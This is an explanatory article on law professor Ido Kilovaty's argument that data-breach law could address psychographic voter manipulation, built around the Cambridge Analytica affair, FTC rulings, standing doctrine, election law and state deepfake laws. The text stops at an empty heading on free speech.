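# Ido Kilovaty on data-driven manipulation, AI persuasion and political microtargeting

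## Kilovaty's work and the Cambridge Analytica affair

Ido Kilovaty is a law professor at the University of Arkansas who writes about cybersecurity, privacy and computer crime. *Legally Cognizable Manipulation* (Kilovaty, 2019) examines how political groups and foreign governments use data to study potential voters' personalities, then send each voter messages meant to exploit that voter's weaknesses. This practice had caused alarm after the 2016 US election. Kilovaty argued that it endangers autonomy, privacy and democracy, and that data-breach law, which American courts and regulators have mostly used against identity theft and fraud, could help contain it.

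Kilovaty was writing about data-driven manipulation by 21 March 2018, four days after newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the Facebook data of about 50 million people. The affair became the standard example of manipulating voters with their own data.

Psychographic profiling means inferring someone's personality traits and weaknesses from data to predict or influence their behaviour. Political microtargeting means sending different political messages to individuals or small groups based on data about them. A campaign can microtarget voters by age or postcode alone, without profiling their psychology. Cambridge Analytica attracted so much attention because it offered both psychographic profiling and microtargeting.

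### Career and writings

Kilovaty came to this subject from international law. He studied at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and at Berkeley, then earned a doctorate at Georgetown, where he researched how international law deals with harmful cross-border cyber operations, according to Just Security's author page *Ido Kilovaty*. He spent two years at Yale Law School, with fellowships at its Center for Global Legal Challenges and its Information Society Project. There he ran a project on cyber conflict with Yale's computer scientists. He also helped teach a course on the subject to law students and computer science majors, according to the University of Tulsa's *Cybersecurity law scholar Ido Kilovaty joins TU Law*.

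Kilovaty joined the law faculty at Tulsa in July 2018, and for the following academic year he was also a cybersecurity policy fellow at the think tank New America. He has since moved to the University of Arkansas, which hired him to teach criminal law, criminal procedure, cybersecurity and cyber crime, according to its announcement *School of Law Welcomes Three New Faculty Members and One Visiting Professor*. Lawfare's author page *Ido Kilovaty* lists him as an associate professor there.

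His public writing on manipulation, and on the election interference that led him to it, runs as follows:

- *Doxfare* (2018), in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, on politically motivated leaks and the international norm against intervening in another state's affairs.
- *Data Breach Through Social Engineering* (21 March 2018), an essay on Cambridge Analytica for the *Harvard Law Review* blog.
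- *Legally Cognizable Manipulation* (2019), his main article on the manipulation of voters.
- *Psychological Data Breach Harms* (2021), on the emotional and mental injuries that follow a breach.
- *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (15 May 2024), for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.
- *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), a law review article that develops the Lawfare piece.

"Manipulation" does not mean the same thing throughout that list. In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), Kilovaty wrote about people who trick AI systems into producing forbidden output, and in *Hacking Generative AI* (2025) he argued that doing so can break federal hacking law. Neither piece concerns AI systems that influence people. Harvard Law Review's author page *Ido Kilovaty*, written before he moved to Tulsa, lists Lawfare, Just Security, WIRED and TechCrunch among his outlets, so he presumably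 wrote for Lawfare before 2018 as well. No Lawfare article by him on the manipulation of voters is known. The sources for his views on that subject are the 2018 essay and the 2019 and 2021 articles.

### What happened

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz on Facebook through an app called thisisyourdigitallife. He ran it outside his university work, through his own company, Global Science Research, in collaboration with Cambridge Analytica. According to the *Guardian* report that Owen (2018) excerpted for Nieman Lab, they paid hundreds of thousands of users, who agreed to let the app collect their data for academic purposes, to take the test. Facebook later said 270,000 people had downloaded the app.

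The other tens of millions of people had their data collected because a friend took the quiz. Facebook's developer interface let an app collect data about the people who installed it and everyone on their friends lists. According to the April 2018 article *The Cambridge Analytica Revelations Show Why Data Privacy is an Essential Right*, most of the people whose data Kogan gathered "did nothing but have one or more quiz-takers among their friends". The first reported total of 50 million works out to about 185 profiles per quiz taker.

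None of this required a trick or a software flaw, and the weakness was already known. Conley (2018), in *After the Facebook Privacy Debacle, It's Time for Clear Steps*, called it the "app gap" and recalled that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had demonstrated the danger with Facebook quizzes in 2009.

Facebook allowed developers to use friends' data to improve the user's experience inside the app, but not to sell it or use it for advertising. Kogan had told Facebook that he wanted the data for research, then gave it to Cambridge Analytica. This transfer, more than the collection, broke Facebook's terms.

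The quiz made the friends' data far more useful to a political consultancy. An analyst with test scores and Facebook data for the same few hundred thousand people can work out which page likes tend to go with which personality traits. The analyst can then use likes alone to estimate the traits of people who never took the test. Cambridge Analytica wanted profiles of people to eventually target them with political advertising.

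Mother Jones reported that, as the 2016 Iowa caucuses approached, Ted Cruz's presidential campaign had paid Cambridge Analytica $4.4 million, with more to come. Donald Trump's campaign hired the firm later. Both campaigns' use of the firm is well established, but how much the Facebook profiles contributed to either campaign is far less clear, and researchers doubt that the profiling worked as advertised.

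On the evening of Friday 16 March 2018, Facebook announced that it was suspending Cambridge Analytica and its parent group, Strategic Communication Laboratories. The next day the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Observer* published their investigations, which relied heavily on Christopher Wylie, a data scientist who had helped to found the firm. Facebook also suspended Wylie's account. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the allegations included that Cambridge Analytica had kept data it had agreed to delete.

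Harvard Law School reported that within days the British authorities, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and three state attorneys general had opened investigations. On 4 April Facebook raised its estimate to as many as 87 million users, or more than 320 profiles for each person who took the quiz. Some writers still give the figure of 50 million from the first press reports.

### Whether it was a breach

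The *Observer* called the affair one of Facebook's biggest ever data breaches, a description Facebook disputed more strongly than the facts. Carole Cadwalladr, who reported the story, said the company had threatened legal action over it before publication. Paul Grewal, Facebook's deputy general counsel, called the claim "completely false", saying that Kogan had got the data from people who chose to sign up and that "everyone involved gave their consent". Alex Stamos, the chief security officer, was more careful in a tweet he later deleted. He said that the reporting was important but that "breach" was the wrong word under any reasonable definition, and that one could condemn the behaviour and still describe it accurately, according to Graham Cluley's *Cambridge Analytica controversy*.

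Stamos had a good case. Vice's technology desk, though critical of Facebook, agreed that "breach" was the wrong word. Its article *Why We're Not Calling the Cambridge Analytica Story a 'Data Breach'* compared the affair with two undisputed breaches. Hackers had exploited a bug to steal the records of more than 140 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, and Russian hackers had tricked John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, into giving up an email password. Kogan had done neither, and had collected the data through a function that Facebook then offered to every developer. Vice thought this made the story worse, because the collection was ordinary business.

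Grewal's argument from consent is much weaker. About 270,000 of the 50 million people affected had signed up for the app, roughly half of one percent. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that even the quiz takers had not given informed consent, because nobody could have told them what would eventually happen to their data. Justin Hendrix of NYC Media Lab asked why Facebook had taken more than two years to tell the public, and whether it had broken any law by failing to notify the people affected. A contributor to The Conversation rejected the terms "breach" and "leak" and blamed a scholar who had violated research ethics and a university that had not stopped him.

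The missing consent was not necessarily a legal wrong. In a white paper on the affair, Bambauer (2019) accepted that the friends had never agreed to the app's terms, but argued that treating lack of consent as an injury in itself would be a major departure from American law. On this view, the friends have a grievance but may not have a legal claim.

Kilovaty took the opposite side from Facebook within the week. His essay for the *Harvard Law Review* blog opens with Cambridge Analytica's "unauthorized access to, and dubious use of" the data, and in the title he classes the affair as a data breach through social engineering, the security term for gaining access by deceiving people instead of breaking software. The term suggests a reply to Stamos, that a false story about academic research can gain access as well as a stolen password can. But Facebook already gave access to any developer, and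 Kogan's story mattered mainly to what he was allowed to do afterwards.

### What data-breach law requires

The label "data breach" mattered because a breach triggers legal duties. Data-breach law in the United States is a patchwork of state statutes, federal enforcement and court decisions. Data-security statutes require companies to protect personal information with reasonable safeguards. Every state also has a breach-notification statute, which requires companies to tell people when an outsider has acquired certain information about them, typically a name together with information such as a Social Security number or bank details. Kilovaty (2021) pointed out in *Psychological Data Breach Harms* that companies often need not disclose a breach that is unlikely to cause financial harm. The FTC can act against a company whose poor security amounts to an unfair or deceptive practice, and the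 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, applies to the intruder. People whose data was exposed can sue, but they usually have to prove harm, and in federal court they also need standing, which requires a concrete injury. Citron and Solove (2022) described the case law on privacy harm as an incoherent jumble. They also noted that, after the Supreme Court's decisions in *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*, federal courts can dismiss a privacy claim even where Congress has created the right to bring it.

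Breach notification statutes fit the Cambridge Analytica affair badly. They do not usually cover page likes and friends lists, Facebook's own interface had supplied the data, and nobody lost money. A lawyer for Facebook could plausibly have advised in 2018 that the company owed no breach notice to any of the 87 million affected users.

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in their book *Breached!* that data-security law fails because it focuses too much on the breach itself. Hartzog brought the book before Vermont's legislature in *Unifying Data Privacy and Security* (2026).

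### What counts as manipulation

Many critics objected most to what Cambridge Analytica meant to do with the data, and the vocabulary for that objection comes from philosophy. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. This definition excludes both open appeals to someone's fears and hidden influence that exploits no weakness.

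This sets manipulation apart from persuasion and coercion, which the same philosophers discuss in a longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019). Someone who persuades offers reasons that the other person can weigh and reject. Someone who coerces removes the acceptable alternatives, as when an employer threatens to sack anyone who votes the wrong way. The worker has been wronged, but understands what is happening and can resent it. To manipulate a voter, a campaign might infer from her Facebook likes that she is unusually anxious, and fill her feed with stories about burglaries because anxious people respond to them. She experiences the resulting vote as her own decision. She may know in a general way that advertisers target her, and still have no idea that she was shown these stories because she is anxious.

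Manipulation can cost people money when the manipulator is selling something. Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm is to autonomy, because the manipulator subverts a person's power to decide, and liberal democracy depends on respect for that power. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, thought the paper's main contribution was to treat manipulation as a harm distinct from those technology policy usually addresses.

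The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, and the title of a later article calls it "sometimes hidden, always careless" (Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*). If secrecy is essential, a label telling voters why they are seeing an advertisement might solve the problem, but otherwise a campaign could add the label and still manipulate them.

On either account, how the manipulator got the data makes no difference. A campaign could manipulate voters with records it bought lawfully, and a thief could steal the same records to empty bank accounts without manipulating anyone. Because data-breach law starts from the theft, Kilovaty has to connect theft to manipulation to use that law against manipulation.

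## How Kilovaty would use data-breach law against manipulation

Kilovaty (2019) connects data-breach law to manipulation by looking at how people now use the data they obtain. A stolen card number is valuable in itself because a thief can spend money with it. In the abstract of *Legally Cognizable Manipulation*, Kilovaty describes a newer kind of misuse, in which the data is valuable for what an analyst can infer from it. For example, a list of the pages somebody likes is useless to a credit card fraudster but may help a campaign guess how that person will react to an advertisement.

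Kilovaty says the manipulation of voters starts when websites and apps collect huge amounts of information about their users, not all of it personal. AI analytics turn this information into profiles, and each voter then gets an individual stream of information or misinformation. He says this harms autonomy, privacy and democracy.

Kilovaty calls the danger of manipulation considerable and immediate, partly because he thinks the techniques work, which researchers dispute. A voter who loses autonomy could in principle sue, but damage to democracy affects everyone, including people no campaign targeted. Citron and Solove (2022) point out in *Privacy Harms* that American judges think of harm in individual terms and strongly favour immediate physical and financial injuries. Even a court that accepted Kilovaty's whole account would still struggle to remedy the damage to democracy.

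### From identity theft to manipulation

A company that skimps on data security saves money, while its customers suffer most of the consequences of a theft and can't see how well the company guards their data. Kilovaty thinks data-breach law is meant to protect people from such risks by narrowing the gap between what companies know and what consumers know. Yet courts have tended to offer remedies only for identity theft or fraud that has already happened. He argues that this defeats the law's purpose, because people who obtain breached data now also use it for political manipulation. Courts and regulators could use their existing powers to take such manipulation into account.

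This is reasonable as an argument about purpose. A hospital that leaves its records unprotected has been equally careless whether the thief opens credit cards in patients' names or sells a political campaign a list of anxious patients. American courts have also held a data seller responsible for non-financial harm. Citron and Solove describe the case of Amy Boyer. The data broker Docusearch had someone phone her and lie about the reason for the call to find out where she worked, then sold the address to a man who went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held in 2003 that the broker had owed Boyer reasonable care because it should have known that stalkers use such services. A killing is much easier to recognise as an injury than a changed vote, but Kilovaty needs the same principle, that a company holding data can be responsible for someone else's foreseeable misuse of it.

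Large settlements of data-breach cases have become common. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists settlements of $380.5 million by Equifax, $350 million by T-Mobile and $190 million by Capital One. If the law counted manipulation as a harm, a company that lost data useful only for profiling could face similar claims, and would have more reason to protect that data.

Kilovaty does not think applying data-breach law to manipulation would be enough, and he expects that governments will eventually need new rules. He offers it as a fallback that would also reduce what he calls the "sense of lawlessness" around the misuse of data.

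### Emotional harm

In *Psychological Data Breach Harms* (2021), Kilovaty applies similar reasoning to the psychological harm caused by data breaches. He cites research in psychology, psychiatry and internet studies showing that breach victims can suffer serious emotional and mental conditions. Legislators and judges have mostly assumed that breaches cause only financial harm.

Kilovaty thinks data-breach victims are unlikely to sue and would probably lose if they did, either because they lack standing or because their distress does not fit an established legal claim. The company that lost their data has no duty to help them cope. Kilovaty wants regulators and courts to recognise psychological harm from the outset, recommends remedies, and calls for a wider legal definition of "personal information".

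Precedent supports his pessimism about lawsuits. In *Federal Aviation Administration v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court read "actual damages" in the federal Privacy Act to mean financial loss, so a plaintiff could recover nothing for emotional distress alone. In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), Solove and Citron criticized courts for having no coherent theory of when anxiety or the risk of future injury counts as harm for standing. The Supreme Court has not supplied one since. In *TransUnion* (2021), it suggested that distress over a future risk might be a concrete injury but declined to decide. Lower courts have ruled both ways, according to *Emotionally Unstable*, a note in the *Fordham Law Review*.

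Courts do allow some of these lawsuits. In 2022 a federal appeals court let a woman sue her former employer after hackers published her data on the dark web. The trial judge had dismissed the case as speculative because someone still had to download the data and successfully misuse it. But both courts were concerned with the risk of identity theft rather than manipulation.

Emotional harm fits data-breach law better than manipulation does. Someone who can't sleep after a breach knows something is wrong, and a psychiatrist can testify to it, but a successfully manipulated voter may feel fine. A judge could therefore accept everything in the 2021 article and still dismiss a claim over manipulation. Of the article's proposals, the wider definition of "personal information" would help manipulated voters most.

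### A voter whose friend took the quiz

Maya is a hypothetical voter, not an example from Kilovaty's work. In 2014 her friend installs Kogan's quiz app, which also collects Maya's data. An analyst infers from her page likes that she is anxious. Before the 2016 election, a campaign fills her feed with stories about burglaries.

*Cambridge Analytica and the Meaning of Privacy Harm* (Bambauer, 2019) describes what the app could collect about someone like Maya. Bambauer was in the same position, because one of her friends had taken the quiz. The app could collect the public profiles of a quiz taker's friends, including their page likes, which Facebook made public by default. By her account, of the data the app could collect about these friends, only their dates of birth and current cities were not already on the open web.

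A typical state notification statute covers a short list of identifying and financial details, which does not include this data. California's list also includes health data and login details, according to Verstraete and Zarsky's *Optimizing Breach Notification* (2021), but those would not help Maya. *Everything Is Not Terminator*, an article on using state law against deceptive AI, called it unclear whether the Cambridge Analytica data included one of the combinations of details that such statutes require. If Bambauer is right about what the app collected from friends, Maya's data did not include any of those combinations.

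States keep adding to their lists of personal information. But when IAPP's *States Continue to Expand Definition of Personal Information* described the trend, no state yet required notice for the loss of persistent identifiers, such as the number that identifies a phone. A legislature could add page likes. But the sensitive fact about Maya is her anxiety, which an analyst inferred later, on another company's computers. Facebook did not hand over that fact. To protect her from the inference, a statute would have to cover whatever an analyst might draw it from, which could be almost anything she does online.

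The European Union comes close to doing that. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including location data and online identifiers. To avoid sending people too many notices, it requires companies to tell individuals about a breach only if it is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk.

Even with a longer list, Maya would be owed notice only if there had been a breach, which most states define as an unlawful and unauthorized acquisition of personal information. Her lawyer would have to argue that the affair was a breach, as Kilovaty (2018) did in *Data Breach Through Social Engineering*, because permission obtained by lying does not count as permission. The lawyer would also have to answer Facebook's reply that every developer had the same access.

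Kilovaty's wider view of harm would matter in states that excuse companies from reporting harmless breaches, because Facebook could no longer call a breach harmless on the grounds that nobody had lost money. But Maya would still get no notice unless a legislature or court also widened the definitions of "personal information" and "breach".

Suppose Maya got a notice anyway. Facebook did acknowledge to Bambauer that her public profile was among the data. Verstraete and Zarsky describe several purposes for such notices, and cite Kilovaty's 2019 article when discussing two of them: deterring lax security and letting people limit the damage. Someone whose bank details have leaked can freeze her credit, but Maya can't change her personality. She might examine political advertisements more carefully, which would weaken any manipulation that depends on her not noticing it. Deterrence also looks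 weak. In a RAND survey that Verstraete and Zarsky mention, just over 10 percent of people had left a company after learning of a breach.

Maya could also sue, and two Supreme Court decisions would govern her standing in federal court. In *Spokeo* (2016), a man complained that a search website had wrongly described him as married and as having professional degrees. The Court held that he needed a concrete injury as well as a violation of a statute. Under *TransUnion*, an intangible injury must bear a close relationship to a harm that American courts have traditionally accepted as a basis for a lawsuit. A credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue for damages over the flag because their injury resembled defamation, but the other 6,332 could not.

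Maya's best argument would be that the disclosure itself injured her. In 2019 a federal judge in California let Facebook users sue over the sharing of their data with Cambridge Analytica and others, holding that disclosing private information is itself an injury. Facebook agreed in 2022 to settle for $725 million. But those users had alleged that Facebook shared material they had restricted to friends, and on Bambauer's account very little of Maya's data fits that description. The ruling also came before *TransUnion*.

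If Maya sued over the manipulation instead, her lawyer would need to compare it to a traditional harm. Fraud requires a false statement, and the burglary stories may all have been true. Undue influence, which courts use to set aside a will or contract when someone has overborne another person's judgment, is a closer match, but it usually involves a relationship of trust. Maya would also have to prove that Cambridge Analytica's profile led the campaign to choose those stories for her. Citron and Solove note that breach victims have trouble tying an identity theft to a particular breach. Maya would have a harder time than they do, because she has no fraudulent account to point to, only a vote that she considers her own decision and might have cast anyway.

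State courts generally do not require standing, so a plaintiff could start her case more easily there. She would still have to show harm later if it is an element of her claim.

### Whether losing control of data is an injury

The law review article *Data Breaches, Self-Realization and Non-Economic Damages* (2025) argues for compensating people for the loss of control over private information itself. Under that approach, Maya could sue over the collection of her data without proving that the campaign then manipulated her, which would make her case much simpler.

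Bambauer objects to treating lack of consent as an injury, because doing so makes personal information something like property, and one person's control over it limits what others can do. Illinois gives people control over their biometric data, so a homeowner there cannot buy a security system that recognises visitors' faces. Bambauer also cites a study of home loans around San Francisco, which found that applicants in counties that made privacy the default paid higher interest rates and defaulted more often, because banks could not match borrowers to loans as well. She thinks requiring consent for inferences would be even worse, since websites constantly draw inferences about their users to improve their services.

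These objections are weaker against Kilovaty than against people who want compensation for loss of control over data alone. In the 2019 article he worries about a particular use of data, and Bambauer herself thinks policymakers should look for harmful uses instead of regulating research and inference as such. Her stronger objection is that nobody has yet distinguished unacceptable manipulation from acceptable persuasion clearly enough to write a law.

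Barack Obama's 2012 campaign is a good test case. It urged supporters to install a Facebook app that collected their friends' data, analysed the data to find potential supporters, then asked the people who had installed the app to contact those friends. The friends had consented to no more than Maya had, so a rule based on consent would treat the two campaigns alike. A rule based on manipulation might distinguish them, because an undecided voter who hears from a friend knows who is talking to her and what the friend wants, even if she doesn't know that a campaign picked her out. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as covert influence that exploits a weakness in how someone decides. Under that definition, the burglary stories would probably count as manipulation and the Obama campaign's approach probably wouldn't. But a judge applying it would have to examine the messages,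 the reasons for choosing each recipient and what each recipient understood, which would be hard in a case about millions of people.

Citron and Solove count manipulation among the harms to autonomy, alongside coercion and lack of control, and argue that courts should recognise such harms. Many privacy violations harm a great many people slightly, so the harm looks negligible to a judge who considers one plaintiff at a time. In their view, courts should require proof of harm only where it serves the purpose of the lawsuit. If the purpose is to make companies obey a privacy statute, Maya's inability to trace the effect on her vote should not end the case. Their approach is the most promising answer to her problem, but it would require the Supreme Court to retreat from *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*, or legislatures to send such cases to state courts.

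Citron and Solove support Kilovaty only in part. They count manipulation as a privacy harm, and they deliberately treat privacy harms separately from data-breach harms, which they say often consist of anxiety or a risk of identity theft or fraud. One can agree with them that the law should recognise manipulation as an injury and still doubt that it should do so through data-breach law.

### When there is no breach

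That doubt grows when a platform uses its own data. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues cite a journalistic investigation which found that Facebook let advertisers target vulnerable teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Such targeting doesn't require stolen data. If a campaign paid Facebook to show Maya the burglary stories, and Facebook picked her out using its own records, she could suffer the same manipulation, and data-breach law wouldn't help her.

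Suing over the profiling itself has not worked well either. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), cardholders sued the company for sorting them by their spending habits and using the profiles for marketing. An Illinois appeals court found no harm, reasoning that the company had created the value of its lists by categorising and aggregating the names, and had not deprived any cardholder of the value their own name might have.

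Data-breach law also applies mostly to the company that loses the data. In Maya's case, Facebook would pay, while the campaign that manipulated her might owe her nothing. The hacking statute would not apply to a campaign that had bought the profiles without breaking into anything. Stronger breach liability could even favour the largest platforms, which would have good reason to stop sharing data with outsiders but could go on selling the targeting themselves.

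Castro (2018), in *States Should Revisit Their Data Breach Laws*, proposed a simpler reform that would extend notification laws to the misuse of data. Companies could still share data with business partners, but would be accountable for keeping their own commitments and for their choice of partners. The reform would cover Kogan's transfer of data to Cambridge Analytica, which broke Facebook's terms, without requiring anyone to prove manipulation. It would not cover a platform that keeps its commitments but manipulates people with data it lawfully holds.

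Kilovaty's claim in the 2019 abstract covers only breached information and misuse by unauthorized parties. For other forms of manipulation, his argument depends on new rules that he expects governments to need.

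## What consumer protection and election law can reach

Some American law applies to manipulation even when there has been no data breach. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids businesses to deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, and the FTC can enforce it without waiting for an injured consumer to sue. The FTC used Section 5 against Cambridge Analytica, its chief executive, Kogan and Facebook, but it did not charge any of them with manipulation. Election law governs the political campaigns themselves.

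### A false promise about names

A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC presumes that anything a company claims outright is material.

*Opinion of the Commission*, written by Commissioner Phillips, is the FTC's November 2019 ruling against Cambridge Analytica, and it was decided on a lie told to people taking Kogan's survey. Half of them had at first refused to let the app collect their Facebook data. The survey then included a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information", but the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads to that person's profile.

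The other two counts concerned Privacy Shield, a scheme for lawfully moving personal data from the European Union to the United States. Cambridge Analytica kept claiming that it belonged to the scheme and followed its principles for six months after its certification lapsed in May 2018. The company filed for bankruptcy that month and never answered the complaint, so nobody contested the facts.

The first count covered only the 250,000 to 270,000 people who used the app. Nobody had promised anything to their friends, whom the FTC estimated at 50 to 65 million, so Maya, the hypothetical voter whose friend took the quiz, had no false statement to complain about.

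The ruling describes the profiling at length. Kogan's company agreed to score people in 11 states on five personality traits and match the scores to voter records. The partners ran a trial first because the scores were worth little unless they could be matched to voters. But the profiling itself was not the offence. If the survey had admitted that it collected user IDs, the first count would have failed, and the firm could still have profiled the same people.

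The FTC's remedy went further than its charge, because it ordered the company to destroy the data and everything derived from it, including algorithms. The commissioners also voted 5–0 to accept settlements that imposed similar terms on Kogan and the chief executive, Alexander Nix. The order required the company to destroy even inferences such as an analyst's conclusion that Maya is anxious, which a breach notice could do nothing about. But it came three years after the election, and Phillips noted that other people still held some of the data or models built from it.

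Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and substantially change its operations to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 FTC order by deceiving users about their control over their information. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the settlement left Facebook's behavioural advertising business intact.

The FTC could try to argue that the targeting itself is deceptive because a platform that hides why Maya is seeing burglary stories omits material information. But the legal test concerns a consumer's choices about a product, and a vote is not a choice about a product. The FTC's authority over corporations is also limited to those run for profit, which excludes an ordinary campaign committee, so the agency can pursue the campaign's data vendor much more easily than the campaign.

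### Unfairness

Unfairness looks more promising because it doesn't require a false statement. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Maya could hardly avoid an influence she didn't know about. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC describes its usual target as seller behaviour that takes advantage of an obstacle to free consumer decisions, which is close to the philosophers' definition of manipulation. The statement also allows the FTC to add up small harms to many people, which a judge hearing one voter's lawsuit would struggle to do.

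Substantial injury is hard to prove. Under the same policy statement, emotional and other subjective harms do not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and Congress has since barred the FTC from relying primarily on public policy. Damage to democracy therefore can't be the main basis for an unfairness case. Companies accused of poor data security have argued that the FTC must prove specific harm to consumers, and at least one court has agreed. In his 2021 article, Kilovaty included FTC enforcement among the areas of law that generally ignore non-monetary harm. New America's *OTI and EPIC Urge FTC to Recognize the Full Scope* (2026) reports that two advocacy groups asked the agency in February to look beyond financial loss and overt deception.

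The FTC has tested a broader view of injury in a lawsuit against Kochava, a company that sold location data detailed enough to follow individual phones to "sensitive locations". It sued in August 2022 on a single count of unfairness. A federal judge in Idaho dismissed the first complaint, then let an amended version proceed in 2024. Meal argues in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* that the court misread the statute. If courts accept the FTC's theory, a company that sells personality profiles might be vulnerable to a similar claim. But the agency tied Kochava's sales to dangers such as stalking and job loss, and it would have to identify a comparable injury to manipulated voters.

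Congress could settle whether manipulation counts as a wrong in commerce by naming it in the statute. The Jotwell review of Susser and colleagues suggested making it a third prohibited act, alongside deception and unfairness, and covering any strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Campaigns would still fall outside the FTC's authority.

### From shoppers to voters

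Consumer law already had a theory of data-driven manipulation when Kogan was running his surveys in the summer of 2014. That August, in *Digital Market Manipulation*, the law professor Ryan Calo built on the work of Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who coined the term "market manipulation" in 1999 for the way companies exploit the limits of consumers' reasoning. For example, shops price things at $9.99 because people read it as nearer $9 than $10. Every shopper sees the same price tag, but Calo argued that companies with enough data can find, and even trigger, a particular person's weaknesses. His example is an obese man trying not to snack who gets a text from the nearest donut shop just when he is least able to resist.

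Hanson and Kysar also explained why companies would exploit their customers' biases even if they disliked doing so. A company that refuses may lose business to competitors that do it. Campaigns face at least as much pressure, since the loser of an election gets nothing.

The theory is also harder to apply to voters. Calo can measure the donut shop's text against the man's own interest in losing weight, and can point to money spent badly. A vote has no comparable measure, since Maya may really care about burglary and no regulator should decide which candidate was in her interest. The harm to autonomy does carry over to voters. Calo discusses it alongside economic and privacy harm, and the FTC finds it the hardest to count.

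Calo proposed changing companies' incentives by holding them to research ethics through internal review boards and by making them offer a paid version of their services with more privacy. Even a modestly independent review board would have questioned Kogan's survey. The paid version seems less useful against political manipulation, because the people most easily manipulated may be the least likely to pay. Meta later offered Europeans a subscription without advertising, and the European Commission fined it €200 million in 2025 for giving users too little choice.

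### What election law leaves alone

Federal election law mostly regulates money. It limits contributions, requires campaigns to report their spending, and requires many advertisements to state who paid for them. It also bans foreign nationals from spending on American elections or taking part in a campaign's decisions about spending. A campaign that let Nix direct its budget might have broken that last rule because he is a British citizen, regardless of the methods he used.

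None of these rules restricts which voters a campaign may address or forbids it to use their personality traits. A campaign could comply fully by disclosing every payment to its profiling firm and putting its name on the burglary advertisements. States supply campaigns with voter lists, the kind of record that Kogan's scores were matched to. State consumer privacy laws mostly regulate businesses.

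Platforms have voluntarily imposed some limits, which they can drop at any time. In 2019 Google restricted the targeting of election advertisements to age, gender and location, and in 2022 Meta removed targeting options based on sensitive interests such as political beliefs. In *Privacy’s “Three Mile Island” and the Need to Protect Political Privacy*, Brescia (2022) acknowledged that some companies had acted voluntarily after Cambridge Analytica but still saw a need for legal protection.

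Rhum's *Information Fiduciaries and Political Microtargeting* offers a framework for holding platforms responsible. An information fiduciary is a company that owes duties to the people whose data it holds, somewhat as a doctor does to patients. This would help Maya where the law of undue influence does not, because it would create the relationship of trust that an undue influence claim usually needs. It would also apply when a platform uses its own data and there has been no data breach.

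### AI in campaign messages

Lawmakers have focused much more on fake videos than on targeting. The Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write a rule for AI in campaign advertisements, saying that an existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign applies whatever technology the impostor uses. Shapanka told campaigns in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that without federal AI rules or consensus among the states, they had to manage the risks of outdated laws written for other problems.

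By June 2026, 31 states had laws on election deepfakes, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Twenty-eight of those states require disclosure, so a campaign can often keep running a fabricated video if it adds a warning. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes even if they carry a warning.

Compliance in the 2026 midterms was poor. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many of the ads did not disclose the use of AI, and blamed the patchwork of state laws. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported that campaigns were attacking their rivals with AI-generated fakes, some obvious and others more convincing.

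Even full compliance with these laws would do little for Maya, because they address whether an advertisement shows something that never happened. If her burglary stories are true, or an AI system wrote them without faking a candidate's face or voice, a typical deepfake law does not address why she received them.

### Foreign leaks

Kilovaty's closest work on elections, *Doxfare* (2018), is about stolen emails. It argues from international law, which traditionally forbids one state to intervene in another's internal affairs only if it uses coercion. He coined "doxfare" for a state hacking into a foreign computer system and publishing what it finds to influence the other country's affairs. His main example is the theft of Democratic National Committee emails. WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 of them on 22 July 2016, days before the party's convention, and another 8,000 two days before the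 election.

The United States had not been coerced, but Kilovaty proposed that severely disrupting a protected process, such as an election, should be enough to make a leak unlawful. The hacker's intent and the invasiveness of the hack would be further evidence. He compared the tactic to reflexive control, a Soviet theory of studying an opponent's psychology and then arranging the information he sees so that he makes the decision you want, seemingly of his own free will. Cambridge Analytica promised to do much the same to voters.

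One case in the history Kilovaty recounts is awkward for his argument. In 1956 the CIA obtained Nikita Khrushchev's secret speech denouncing Stalin, and President Eisenhower had it sent to the *New York Times*. Kilovaty distinguishes this leak because it involved much less material, put spies at greater risk, and aimed to expose atrocities rather than undermine trust in democracy. The difference in aim matters most, and governments will rarely agree about it.

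In both *Doxfare* and the 2019 article, Kilovaty argues that technology has made a rule's idea of harm too narrow, whether that harm is coercion, as in *Doxfare*, or financial loss, as in the 2019 article. Both arguments also begin with someone obtaining data they should not have. In *Doxfare*, he openly accepts that the concept therefore excludes disinformation and propaganda, which need no hack. It would also exclude tailored propaganda sent by a foreign government that had bought voter profiles lawfully.

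### The free-speech objection

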